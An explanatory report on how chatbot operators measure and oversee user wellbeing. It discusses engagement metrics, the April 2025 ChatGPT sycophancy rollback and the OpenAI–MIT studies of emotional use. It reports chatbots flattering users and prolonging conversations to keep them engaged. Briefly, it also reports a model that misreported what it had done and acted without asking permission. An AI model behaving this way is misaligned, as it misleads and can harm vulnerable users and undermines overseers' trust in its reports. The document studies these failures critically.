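# Measuring and overseeing user wellbeing in emotionally engaging AI chatbots

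## What can be measured, and who can review it

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. People use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for almost any purpose, and companion chatbots, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. They seek comfort from both kinds, confide in them and express attachment to them, which is commonly called affective use. The company that runs a chatbot, its operator, holds the records of this use, but those records alone are not enough to determine whether it benefits people.

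Affective use extends well beyond companion apps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the start of an experiment with 2,028 UK adults, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, mostly through general assistants. Only 4% did so daily. For the United States, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) gives a figure of 27% of adult internet users, though its definition includes anyone who used a chatbot for amusement. Of these users, 20% had turned to one when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of generative-AI users with severe psychological distress turn to it for help, compared with nearly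 a third of all adult users.

Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that operators call companion-like use rare. That can be true even if surveys find it common. A survey counts people who did something at least once over several months. An operator that counts conversations will get a much smaller share from the same people, because someone who confides in a chatbot once a month may also ask it forty questions about spreadsheets.

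People give fairly consistent reasons for turning to chatbots. Users of ChatGPT and Replika interviewed for *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) valued replies that resonated emotionally, as well as the constant availability and endless tolerance that no friend can offer. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) adds that people turn to a chatbot during the hours when they cannot reach formal care. Of the Americans surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better afterwards, while 16% feel worse. More than a third said the chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

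Software companies routinely count usage. Much of the pressure to look further came from outside the companies, through a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites both as background to its tests. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help the people who use them for social and mental health support.

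### Six kinds of measure

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by how many open it each day, how soon they return and how long they stay. Approval is a user's immediate judgement of a response, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two versions. Wellbeing is how a person's life is going. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it for chatbots as the extent to which an interaction supports someone's functioning and life outcomes in the longer term, beyond improving their mood. They show that mood and wellbeing can differ sharply with the examples of an athlete who suffers through a session that does her good and a smoker who enjoys a habit he despises.

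| Kind of measure | Observed directly | Inferred, to reach wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement metrics | Visits, minutes, messages, returns | Why the person came back, and what the time replaced |
| Approval signals | A judgement at the moment of reading | That what pleases now will still look good in a month |
| Classifiers run on conversations | Words in a chat that fit a description | That the label is right and the words reflect the person's life |
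| Offline evaluations | A model's replies to prepared messages | That live replies are similar, and that such replies help or harm |
| Wellbeing questionnaires | People's answers about themselves | That the answers are accurate and the chatbot caused any change |
| Outcomes outside the product | A hospital admission, an evening with friends | That the chatbot had a part in it |

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) at Meta measure engagement by whether a user opens a new session within six hours of the last one ending. They trained a model to predict that return from the text of a conversation and the assistant's reply, and used its scores to forecast the results of A/B tests, which compare different versions of a product on randomly chosen users. On 113 later comparisons, the raw score made 72 firm predictions, of which 31 had the wrong sign. After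 a correction that accounted for, among other things, which model was more capable, none did. Even predicting later usage from a reply therefore needs careful checking, and Meta could check it only because an A/B test provides the real usage figure in seven days. No wellbeing figure is available that quickly. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a user may return within six hours either because the assistant helped or because it did not.

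The same usage log can fit very different changes in a user's life. For example, a hypothetical user, Ruth, might double her time with a chatbot over March, from forty minutes a day to eighty. She could be coming out of a depression and using the chatbot to plan outings and rehearse phone calls to a sister she had stopped calling. She could have a grant application due on the 31st. Or she could have dropped her choir and her Thursday dinners to spend those evenings typing to the chatbot.

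Real data show the same ambiguity. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 1,131 Character.AI users, heavier use overall was associated with higher wellbeing, but use for companionship was associated with lower wellbeing. Asking people their purpose does not fully fix the problem, since 11.8% named companionship as their main use but 51.0% described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner". Correlations also don't show the direction of cause. The isolated Ruth, for example, may have left the choir before she came to rely on her chatbot. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites research on adolescents in which earlier mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health.

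All three Ruths might click the thumbs-up every evening, so her ratings may not tell us which Ruth is using the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues tested whether such ratings last. They adjusted one model's internal workings to make it warmer and more personal, or cooler and more formal, and had people talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between warm and cool versions at any stage. A company that collected engagement ratings only on day one would have overestimated how much people go on liking warmth.

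Classifiers, which are automated tests that label a message or a whole conversation, come closer to the content. They now usually work by having a language model answer a written question about the text. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built twenty-five for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. One checks whether the assistant used a pet name such as "sweetie"; others look for signs of loneliness or dependence across a conversation. Nobody at OpenAI had to read the chats, which protects privacy but also means that nobody checked most of the labels by eye. Phang and colleagues present the results as descriptive statistics about patterns and warn against treating them as precise accounts of single conversations. A classifier would probably pick out the Ruth with the grant application, but it would have more trouble with the other two, because both write about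 being lonely. If Ruth never mentions the choir, the classifier has nothing to label. When a sign is rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the count.

In an offline evaluation, testers send a model prepared messages and grade the replies, with no live user involved. Huang and colleagues used 969 opening messages, all drawn or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and made 3,147 checks for behaviours such as flattery, invented personal experiences, and hooks that prolong a chat. Grok-4.7 did best of 26 models, failing 13.8% of the checks. Failure rates like this are useful for comparing models, or one model before and after an update, but they don't show how often ordinary chats go wrong, because the team selected and rewrote messages for their tendency to provoke these failures. The link between these behaviours and wellbeing comes from earlier research, and Huang and colleagues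 say that a failed check shows a behaviour associated with risk, not that anyone was harmed.

Questionnaires measure wellbeing by asking people about it directly. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard scales for general wellbeing, loneliness, social connection, and depression and anxiety before and after the four weeks, and found no discernible effect of the warmer models on any of these measures. People assigned to talk about their emotions ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to talk about politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. But compared with a separate group who had a single conversation, the people who talked about their emotions had not declined, while those who talked about politics had improved. Whether the result looks like harm or a missed benefit therefore depends on the comparison group. The second comparison is weaker because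 people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

The obvious outcome to measure outside the product is time with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing, and that reduced human interaction linked the two. Data on time with others usually come from questionnaires too, and share their weaknesses. Hospital admissions are more objective. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of users who lost touch with reality during long exchanges with ChatGPT and were involuntarily committed. But the operator does not see admissions, and among many millions of users, some will enter hospital in any given week whatever the chatbot does. To interpret a count, someone would have to link medical records to usage records and know how many admissions to expect anyway.

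### What tuning does to a measure

All of these measures are proxies for user wellbeing, and even a good proxy can become less reliable once a company starts optimizing for it.

Suppose return visits depend on how useful a chatbot's replies are and how strongly they pull the user back by other means, such as flattery, a question at the end of every answer, or a goodbye that discourages leaving. Version A is more useful, which raises return visits by two points. Version B is slightly less useful, which lowers them by one point, but its added pull raises them by four, so the A/B test favours B by three points to two. After dozens of such choices, the product has a lot of pull, because pull is often easier to add than usefulness. Return visits were decent evidence of usefulness at the start, when versions differed in little else. They are now poor evidence, even though they have risen every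 month and nobody set out to manipulate anyone. This pattern is often called Goodhart's law.

Approval signals degrade in the same way. In the usual training method, people compare two replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the one they prefer. People tend to prefer agreement, which leads to sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users even when that means sacrificing truth or the users' interests. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to ChatGPT because of this fault. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the situation. Tests of single replies won't penalise this pattern. Training follows the user's approval because it is immediate and plentiful, whereas any regret comes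 much later.

Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers train and judge on longer-term results, with follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. They acknowledge that follow-ups are noisy and touch on private matters, and that a company optimising for wellbeing must decide what wellbeing is, which risks paternalism. They reply that engagement targets already shape people's lives without any audit, and that users should opt in and be able to overrule the model. Their case is more convincing for evaluation than for training, because once follow-up answers become the target, a model can learn to get users to say they are fine even when they aren't.

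Offline tests face a similar risk when developers can see the questions. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but withheld 229 longer conversations. When they tested newer models on the withheld set, the ranking stayed largely the same, which suggests that recent improvement isn't limited to the published questions.

### Who can review the results

What a reviewer can do depends on which data they see and whether they can change or stop a release.

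The product team sees the figures first and acts on them daily. Meta uses the predicted engagement score to help decide which versions of a model, and which standing instructions to it, enter an A/B test. Later reviewers would never learn about a version that was screened out this way. Li and colleagues recommend human review and oppose automatic launch decisions, but they concede that this kind of screening could discard a version that would have helped users.

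An internal safety team can work from much the same data, but its influence depends on whether it can block a launch. If it can, the product team has to resolve its objections before release. Otherwise, the safety team has to raise concerns about user dependence in a meeting where others can point to a measured gain in usage, and its concerns are usually vaguer. In both cases, the safety team reports to the same executives as the product team.

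Some operators also appoint an outside advisory council, typically of clinicians and researchers. Members bring expertise the company may lack and have less stake in the product. But they see only what the operator chooses to show them, and they can only advise. Their value depends heavily on whether the operator consults them before or after a launch, and whether they may publish disagreements.

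Independent researchers and auditors face a trade-off between access to an operator's data and freedom to publish without its permission. Phang and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, could analyse over three million conversations because the operator was a partner. Researchers without such a partner rely on what they can collect. Zhang and colleagues obtained chat histories from 237 volunteers, and Huang and colleagues used a public archive of chats whose users had given up privacy in exchange for free access. Researchers cannot tell from these samples how common a problem is across the whole user base, but an auditor with a right to inspect the operator's data could. As a more modest first step, Anderson and colleagues ask providers to disclose what each mode of a chatbot is optimised for, so that outsiders can compare its behaviour with its stated aim.

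Regulators can demand records that others can only request, and can penalize companies that refuse. But they tend to act late, often after a death or a lawsuit, and have only the powers the law gives them. If the law requires companies to report a number, its usefulness depends largely on who defines it and whether anyone outside the company can recompute it.

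## The ChatGPT update that won its usage tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT despite doubts from some of its own testers, because users in the trials liked it and came back to it. The company withdrew it within days. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's write-ups and from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

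### How OpenAI chose HH

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had joined OpenAI from consumer software companies and wanted usage figures to guide the product. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told the Times that this was controversial because colleagues who cared about research breakthroughs saw no reason to count users. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

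Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They picked a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those on small groups of users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's accounts don't include figures for the size of HH's lead.

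HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

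OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder account. It acknowledges that some testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because launching despite a vague unease is a smaller mistake than launching after colleagues have identified the problem.

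| Check before launch | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus replies on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
| Vibe check | How the model feels to talk to | "Felt" off |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and returned more |

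OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results solely because of testers' subjective impressions. It chose to launch HH, and everyone had it by Friday 25 April.

Complaints began right away. ChatGPT told one mocking user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes another user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to it than they realised. The developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make serious life decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

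Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback. On Tuesday, Fortune reported, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had been removed for free users and would be removed for paying users next.

The public ridiculed a model that users in the trials had preferred, possibly because a compliment is more convincing in private. A person who hears that her idea is brilliant may well believe it until she sees hundreds of strangers post the same compliment about theirs. Alternatively, most users may have gone on liking HH while a vocal minority forced its withdrawal. OpenAI has the data to distinguish between these explanations but doesn't address the question in its write-ups.

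### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI moved ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users back to GG, a version from late March. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company chose GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

This makes it hard to blame HH for much of the harm that people later linked to ChatGPT. HH was fully available for only about three days. Altman had started to receive puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. They describe the trouble as lasting through the spring and summer. These cases alone don't establish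 that GG caused the crises, because some people in such a large user base would have had one anyway. They do suggest that the public argument in April was about the most visible version of the problem, not the most widespread one.

### How training on approval produced flattery

During the final stage of training, the model writes replies to sample messages, and several reward signals score each reply. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The result depends on the weight given to each signal.

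Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model could reply candidly or with flattery. The main reward signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A signal built from users' ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it has 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply wins whenever user ratings have more than a third of the weight. Neither signal has changed, and the developers may not notice that they have passed that point.

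OpenAI's explanation is similar. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked good when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that investigated HH concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

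The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this because OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then tested it partly by counting them. A good result confirmed that the training had worked, but it was weak evidence that the replies had become more useful.

OpenAI was also training on user feedback before April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, an article for The Wall Street Journal, report that an internal shift towards user feedback had significantly raised the number of daily users. ChatGPT asked people to choose between two replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Schechner and colleagues found that early versions that relied heavily on it barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning.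 Engineers kept using it because people liked the results, even though some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe. The flat test scores mean that the rise in approval had little to do with the model becoming more capable. They don't prove that users were wrong to prefer these versions, since a clearer or kinder explanation can help someone without raising a science score.

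### OpenAI's two explanations and its new launch rules

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release and offer people more control over ChatGPT's personality. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate rating, but it is still a form of approval, and someone can stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that has gradually replaced her friends.

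Willison (2025) found that explanation "relatively thin", but compared the longer one of 2 May to a good engineering report on a system failure. In the 2 May explanation, OpenAI admitted that its launch checks included no test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for the model already prohibited flattering users. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

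A sycophancy test might not have settled whether to release HH. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what such a test would have shown if the company had run one. Someone would have had to decide how much flattery was too much. If they had compared HH with GG, the version already in use, a moderately worse score might not have outweighed a clear win with users.

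The most important change in the May account is to the grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI said it would treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as possible reasons to block one. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH. But OpenAI interprets the rule itself, and it didn't say how strong an objection must be or who makes the final decision.

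A launch rule also has no effect on safety features that the company never builds. After OpenAI and MIT studied emotional use of ChatGPT, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months. It introduced break reminders in August 2025, after reports of severe effects on some users.

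### The case for "healthy engagement"

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it says returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

Return rate is a useful measure because it reflects what people do and covers far more of them than a questionnaire could reach. Unlike session length, it doesn't reward a chatbot for dragging out a conversation. Someone who gets a clear explanation of her lab results in three minutes and comes back the next week counts as a success, and OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also argues that its interests match its users', since people who get real help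 will subscribe and stay. People who don't get that help can cancel or switch to a competitor. A company that ignored return rates would also be slow to notice when an update had made its product worse.

HH is a direct test of this argument, and the result counts against it. People were more likely to return to HH, yet within days OpenAI judged that releasing it had been a mistake. A defender could reply that A/B tests are short and that people tire of flattery. Kirk and colleagues' experiment gives this reply some support, since most of the extra engagement people reported with warm models had faded after four weeks.

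GPT-4o's longer history, however, suggests that many users hadn't tired of its manner after more than a year. According to The Decoder, the model helped produce large jumps in daily users in both 2024 and 2025. When OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Some of that loyalty may have been well founded. One user, Brandon Estrella, says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt. OpenAI (2026) says some subscribers who asked for it back needed it for work such as developing creative ideas. Return rate does not distinguish these people from someone who comes back every night for false assurance that he has discovered a new branch of physics.

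An average also hides harm that affects only a few people. Suppose an update brings back an extra 20,000 of every million users each day, and 500 of them have become dependent on the chatbot. The metric counts all 20,000 as successes. Dependent users raise the metric more than most, because they use the chatbot every day. In OpenAI's study with MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, though this doesn't establish that their use was the cause. The argument from subscriptions has the same weakness, since someone who depends on a product is unlikely to cancel it.

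Return rate is therefore a reasonable way to detect that a chatbot has become useless, but a poor way to detect harm. OpenAI's other criterion, whether people did what they came for, is closer to what matters. It is also harder to measure, and the company's August post doesn't describe how OpenAI measures it.

### Code Orange

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

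A company can meet a target like this without making its chatbot more flattering, for example by making its answers faster and more accurate. Gizmodo reports that a leaked memo from December contained promises to improve speed and reliability. OpenAI could also argue that a safe model protects nobody if people leave it for a less careful competitor. But Turley described the safer model's failure to connect with users as a problem, and staff already knew that training on user preferences was effective at making people feel a connection.

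In December Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, adds that Altman wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two replies users prefer. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believes the company has dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals and can now benefit from the increase in use. Seven months after naming thumbs-up data as a likely cause of the April failure, OpenAI planned to rely more on the same kind of data, confident that its safeguards had improved.

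### Testing before launch in 2026

Those safeguards include sets of test conversations on emotional reliance and mental health, which OpenAI introduced in October 2025. Another language model checks whether each reply breaks the company's policies. For an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI ran its safety tests with the model at its lowest reasoning setting, because most people use that setting.

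OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a more demanding method, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model about mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance and adapts to what the model writes. The method addresses a weakness that Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, had found in GPT-5, which recognised signs of mental illness well but missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all three areas.

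The score is the share of the model's replies that comply with policy, so a conversation with two harmful replies out of forty still scores 95%. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the scores, like Huang and colleagues' failure rates, don't measure how models behave in ordinary use.

These tests also cover only part of what went wrong in April 2025. They should catch a model that encourages someone to depend on it, but probably not one that praises a plan for a soggy cereal cafe, because bad business advice doesn't break a safety policy. Everyday flattery needs its own test, and in May 2025 OpenAI said it was adding one to its launch process.

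OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that concerns about a model's behaviour can now stop a release. The model was more capable than OpenAI's earlier ones and was days or weeks from release. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

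OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a stronger product, over these faults, which it might not have done in April 2025. But the model had also done badly on formal tests of its behaviour, so managers didn't have to choose between good test results and testers' concerns, as they did with HH. The cancellation therefore doesn't show what they would choose now if the two conflicted again.

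## The OpenAI and MIT studies of emotional use

OpenAI already had evidence about emotional use of ChatGPT when it released HH. On 21 March 2025, five weeks before HH reached every user, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies. In the first, OpenAI ran classifiers over more than three million real conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. The second was a randomised trial, led by the MIT team, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks.

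The studies grew out of concern about Advanced Voice Mode, a feature that lets people talk aloud with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI had never studied its users' attachment to ChatGPT, and its researchers expected a humanlike voice to encourage emotional use more than text does.

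### How OpenAI classified the conversations

From late 2024, OpenAI followed two groups of Advanced Voice Mode users. It picked the control users at random. The power users had each ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Once someone had qualified, OpenAI classified their voice conversations for the rest of the study. Phang and colleagues report about 36 million classifications in total. The joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), refers to nearly 40 million "interactions", probably meaning classifications rather than conversations.

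The language model returns yes, no or unsure for each of the twenty-five classifiers. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. Of the twenty narrower ones, twelve apply to the user's messages, six to the assistant's, and two to an exchange between them. One checks whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions, with "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends" as a typical sign. Another checks whether the assistant expresses desires of its own, such as "I want you to keep talking to me" but not "I hope you have a great day!" The model is also instructed to ignore any fiction the user is writing.

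A narrow classifier runs only if at least one of the broad classifiers linked to it returns a yes. Otherwise the system records a no. This saves a lot of computation because most conversations have little emotional content, but a conversation that the broad classifiers miss is also left out of the narrower counts.

Longer conversations are more likely to produce false positives. When the team classified messages one at a time, as it did for the trial, one flagged message was enough to label the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly label about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so this error alone could make them look more emotional than they are.

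Phang and colleagues tested a correction. They replaced the yes-or-no label with the chance that *K* messages, drawn at random from the conversation, would include at least one flagged message. For a conversation of *N* messages, *m* of them flagged, the score is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If *K* is 10, one flagged message in a hundred counts as 0.1 instead of 1. After the correction the heaviest users in the trial scored somewhat lower relative to everyone else, but the overall pattern held. For the platform study, the model read each conversation in a single pass, so errors could not add up message by message in this way.

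To protect privacy, the system kept only the labels, attached to an internal user identifier that let the team follow people over time and match labels to survey answers. The team checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples and gave no error rates. The survey provided some further evidence that the classifiers worked. Among about 400 users with both survey answers and mostly English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend were flagged more often for affection and for seeking support. But part of that agreement was guaranteed, because calling the chatbot a friend is one of the signs one classifier uses.

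OpenAI published the wording of its classifiers, so outsiders can run them on any conversation a user shares, as one researcher later did with the transcripts of a man who had become delusional.

### A small group with much of the emotional use

Power users triggered every classifier more often than control users did, and the one for pet names more than twice as often. But power users differed greatly. Phang and colleagues examined roughly 6,000 who spoke mainly English. For most classifiers, most of these users had almost no flagged conversations, often fewer than 1%. Flags were routine in the top tenth, and a few users had them in more than half of their conversations.

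A platform-wide average hides this pattern. Suppose 1,000 users have 100 conversations each. For 900 of them, one conversation contains an affective cue, and for the other 100, fifty do. Fewer than 6% of all conversations then contain a cue, so an operator can truthfully call emotional use rare, as the joint summary does. Yet a tenth of the users account for about 85% of that use, and half of their conversations are emotional.

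The survey showed much smaller differences between the groups. OpenAI offered eleven multiple-choice questions in a pop-up and received 4,076 responses, 2,333 of them from control users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. The survey may well have missed the users of most interest, because the pop-up appeared only on ChatGPT's website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

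The team also followed power users over time and found that the share of flagged conversations stayed flat or fell for most and rose for a few. This is less reassuring than it seems, because people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use, and many would have drifted back towards their normal habits whatever ChatGPT was like. For those whose emotional use grew, OpenAI could not tell whether the chatbot or something in their lives was responsible.

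One result did seem to confirm the original worry about voice. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers fired between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But the people who chose voice might have been different to begin with, so the researchers had to test this by assigning people to voice or text.

### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. The team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial and earned $100. Each participant received a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

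The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three tasks. One version spoke aloud and was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. Another spoke aloud and was instructed to be "formal, composed, and efficient". The third used only text. For the task, some people received a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on their most treasured memory, some received a practical one, such as learning to budget, and some could talk about whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

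Four questionnaires measured the outcomes. The two quoted items below come from the standard versions of the scales.

| Outcome | Scale and range | What it covers | First recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items, 1 to 4 | Feelings of isolation, e.g. "I lack companionship" | Start |
| Socialising | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items, 0 to 5 | Size of a person's active network, e.g. "How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month?" | Start |
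| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, 9 items, 1 to 5 | Intense longing, subordination, loss of autonomy, self-deception | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 1 to 5 | Preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control, using ChatGPT to change one's mood | End of week 1 |

The socialising scale measures how many people someone is in touch with more than how much time they spend together. If Ruth gives up her Thursday dinners but still sees the same friends once a month, her answer to an item like the one quoted won't change. Because the team first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, the change it reports leaves out any increase during the first few days.

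On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month than at the start. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because everyone in the trial used it. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without a chatbot if they repeated the study.

The trial could fairly test the effects of the ChatGPT version and the task, because the researchers assigned both. In March 2025 the team reported several differences after adjusting for how long each person had used ChatGPT. People assigned either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people assigned text. People assigned personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. The paper's revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects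 of the assigned conditions.

There is good reason to prefer the simpler result, because participants chose how long to talk after they knew which version and task they had, and the version may have influenced that choice. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set task. If an engaging voice keeps people talking, and long conversations harm them, adjusting for minutes removes part of the voice's harm from the estimate. To treat text and voice alike, the team also estimated time from the gaps between messages, which can undercount time spent typing. A text user with the same recorded minutes as a voice user may therefore have used ChatGPT for longer, so the adjustment could make text look worse than it is.

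A deliberately captivating voice did not produce the clear damage that the researchers had feared, but this null result does not prove that design is harmless. People assigned a voice could also type, which blurred the comparison, and many people dropped out. With around 330 people for each version, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, text users showed more affective cues than voice users, the reverse of the pattern in the platform data. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The large gap on the platform therefore reflected who chose voice at least as much as any effect voice had on them.

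### Why heavy use and worse outcomes go together

The finding that attracted most attention was that people who used ChatGPT more, whichever condition they were assigned to, tended to finish the month lonelier, more dependent and in touch with fewer people. The researchers did not assign how much time participants spent using it. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was a modest −0.217, so time accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change. In the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the fall in socialising and the rise in dependence were both statistically significant.

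ChatGPT may have taken up time that people would otherwise have spent with others. It is equally plausible that people with less company had more time for ChatGPT, and there is some evidence for this, as those who reported less socialising at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (correlation −0.09).

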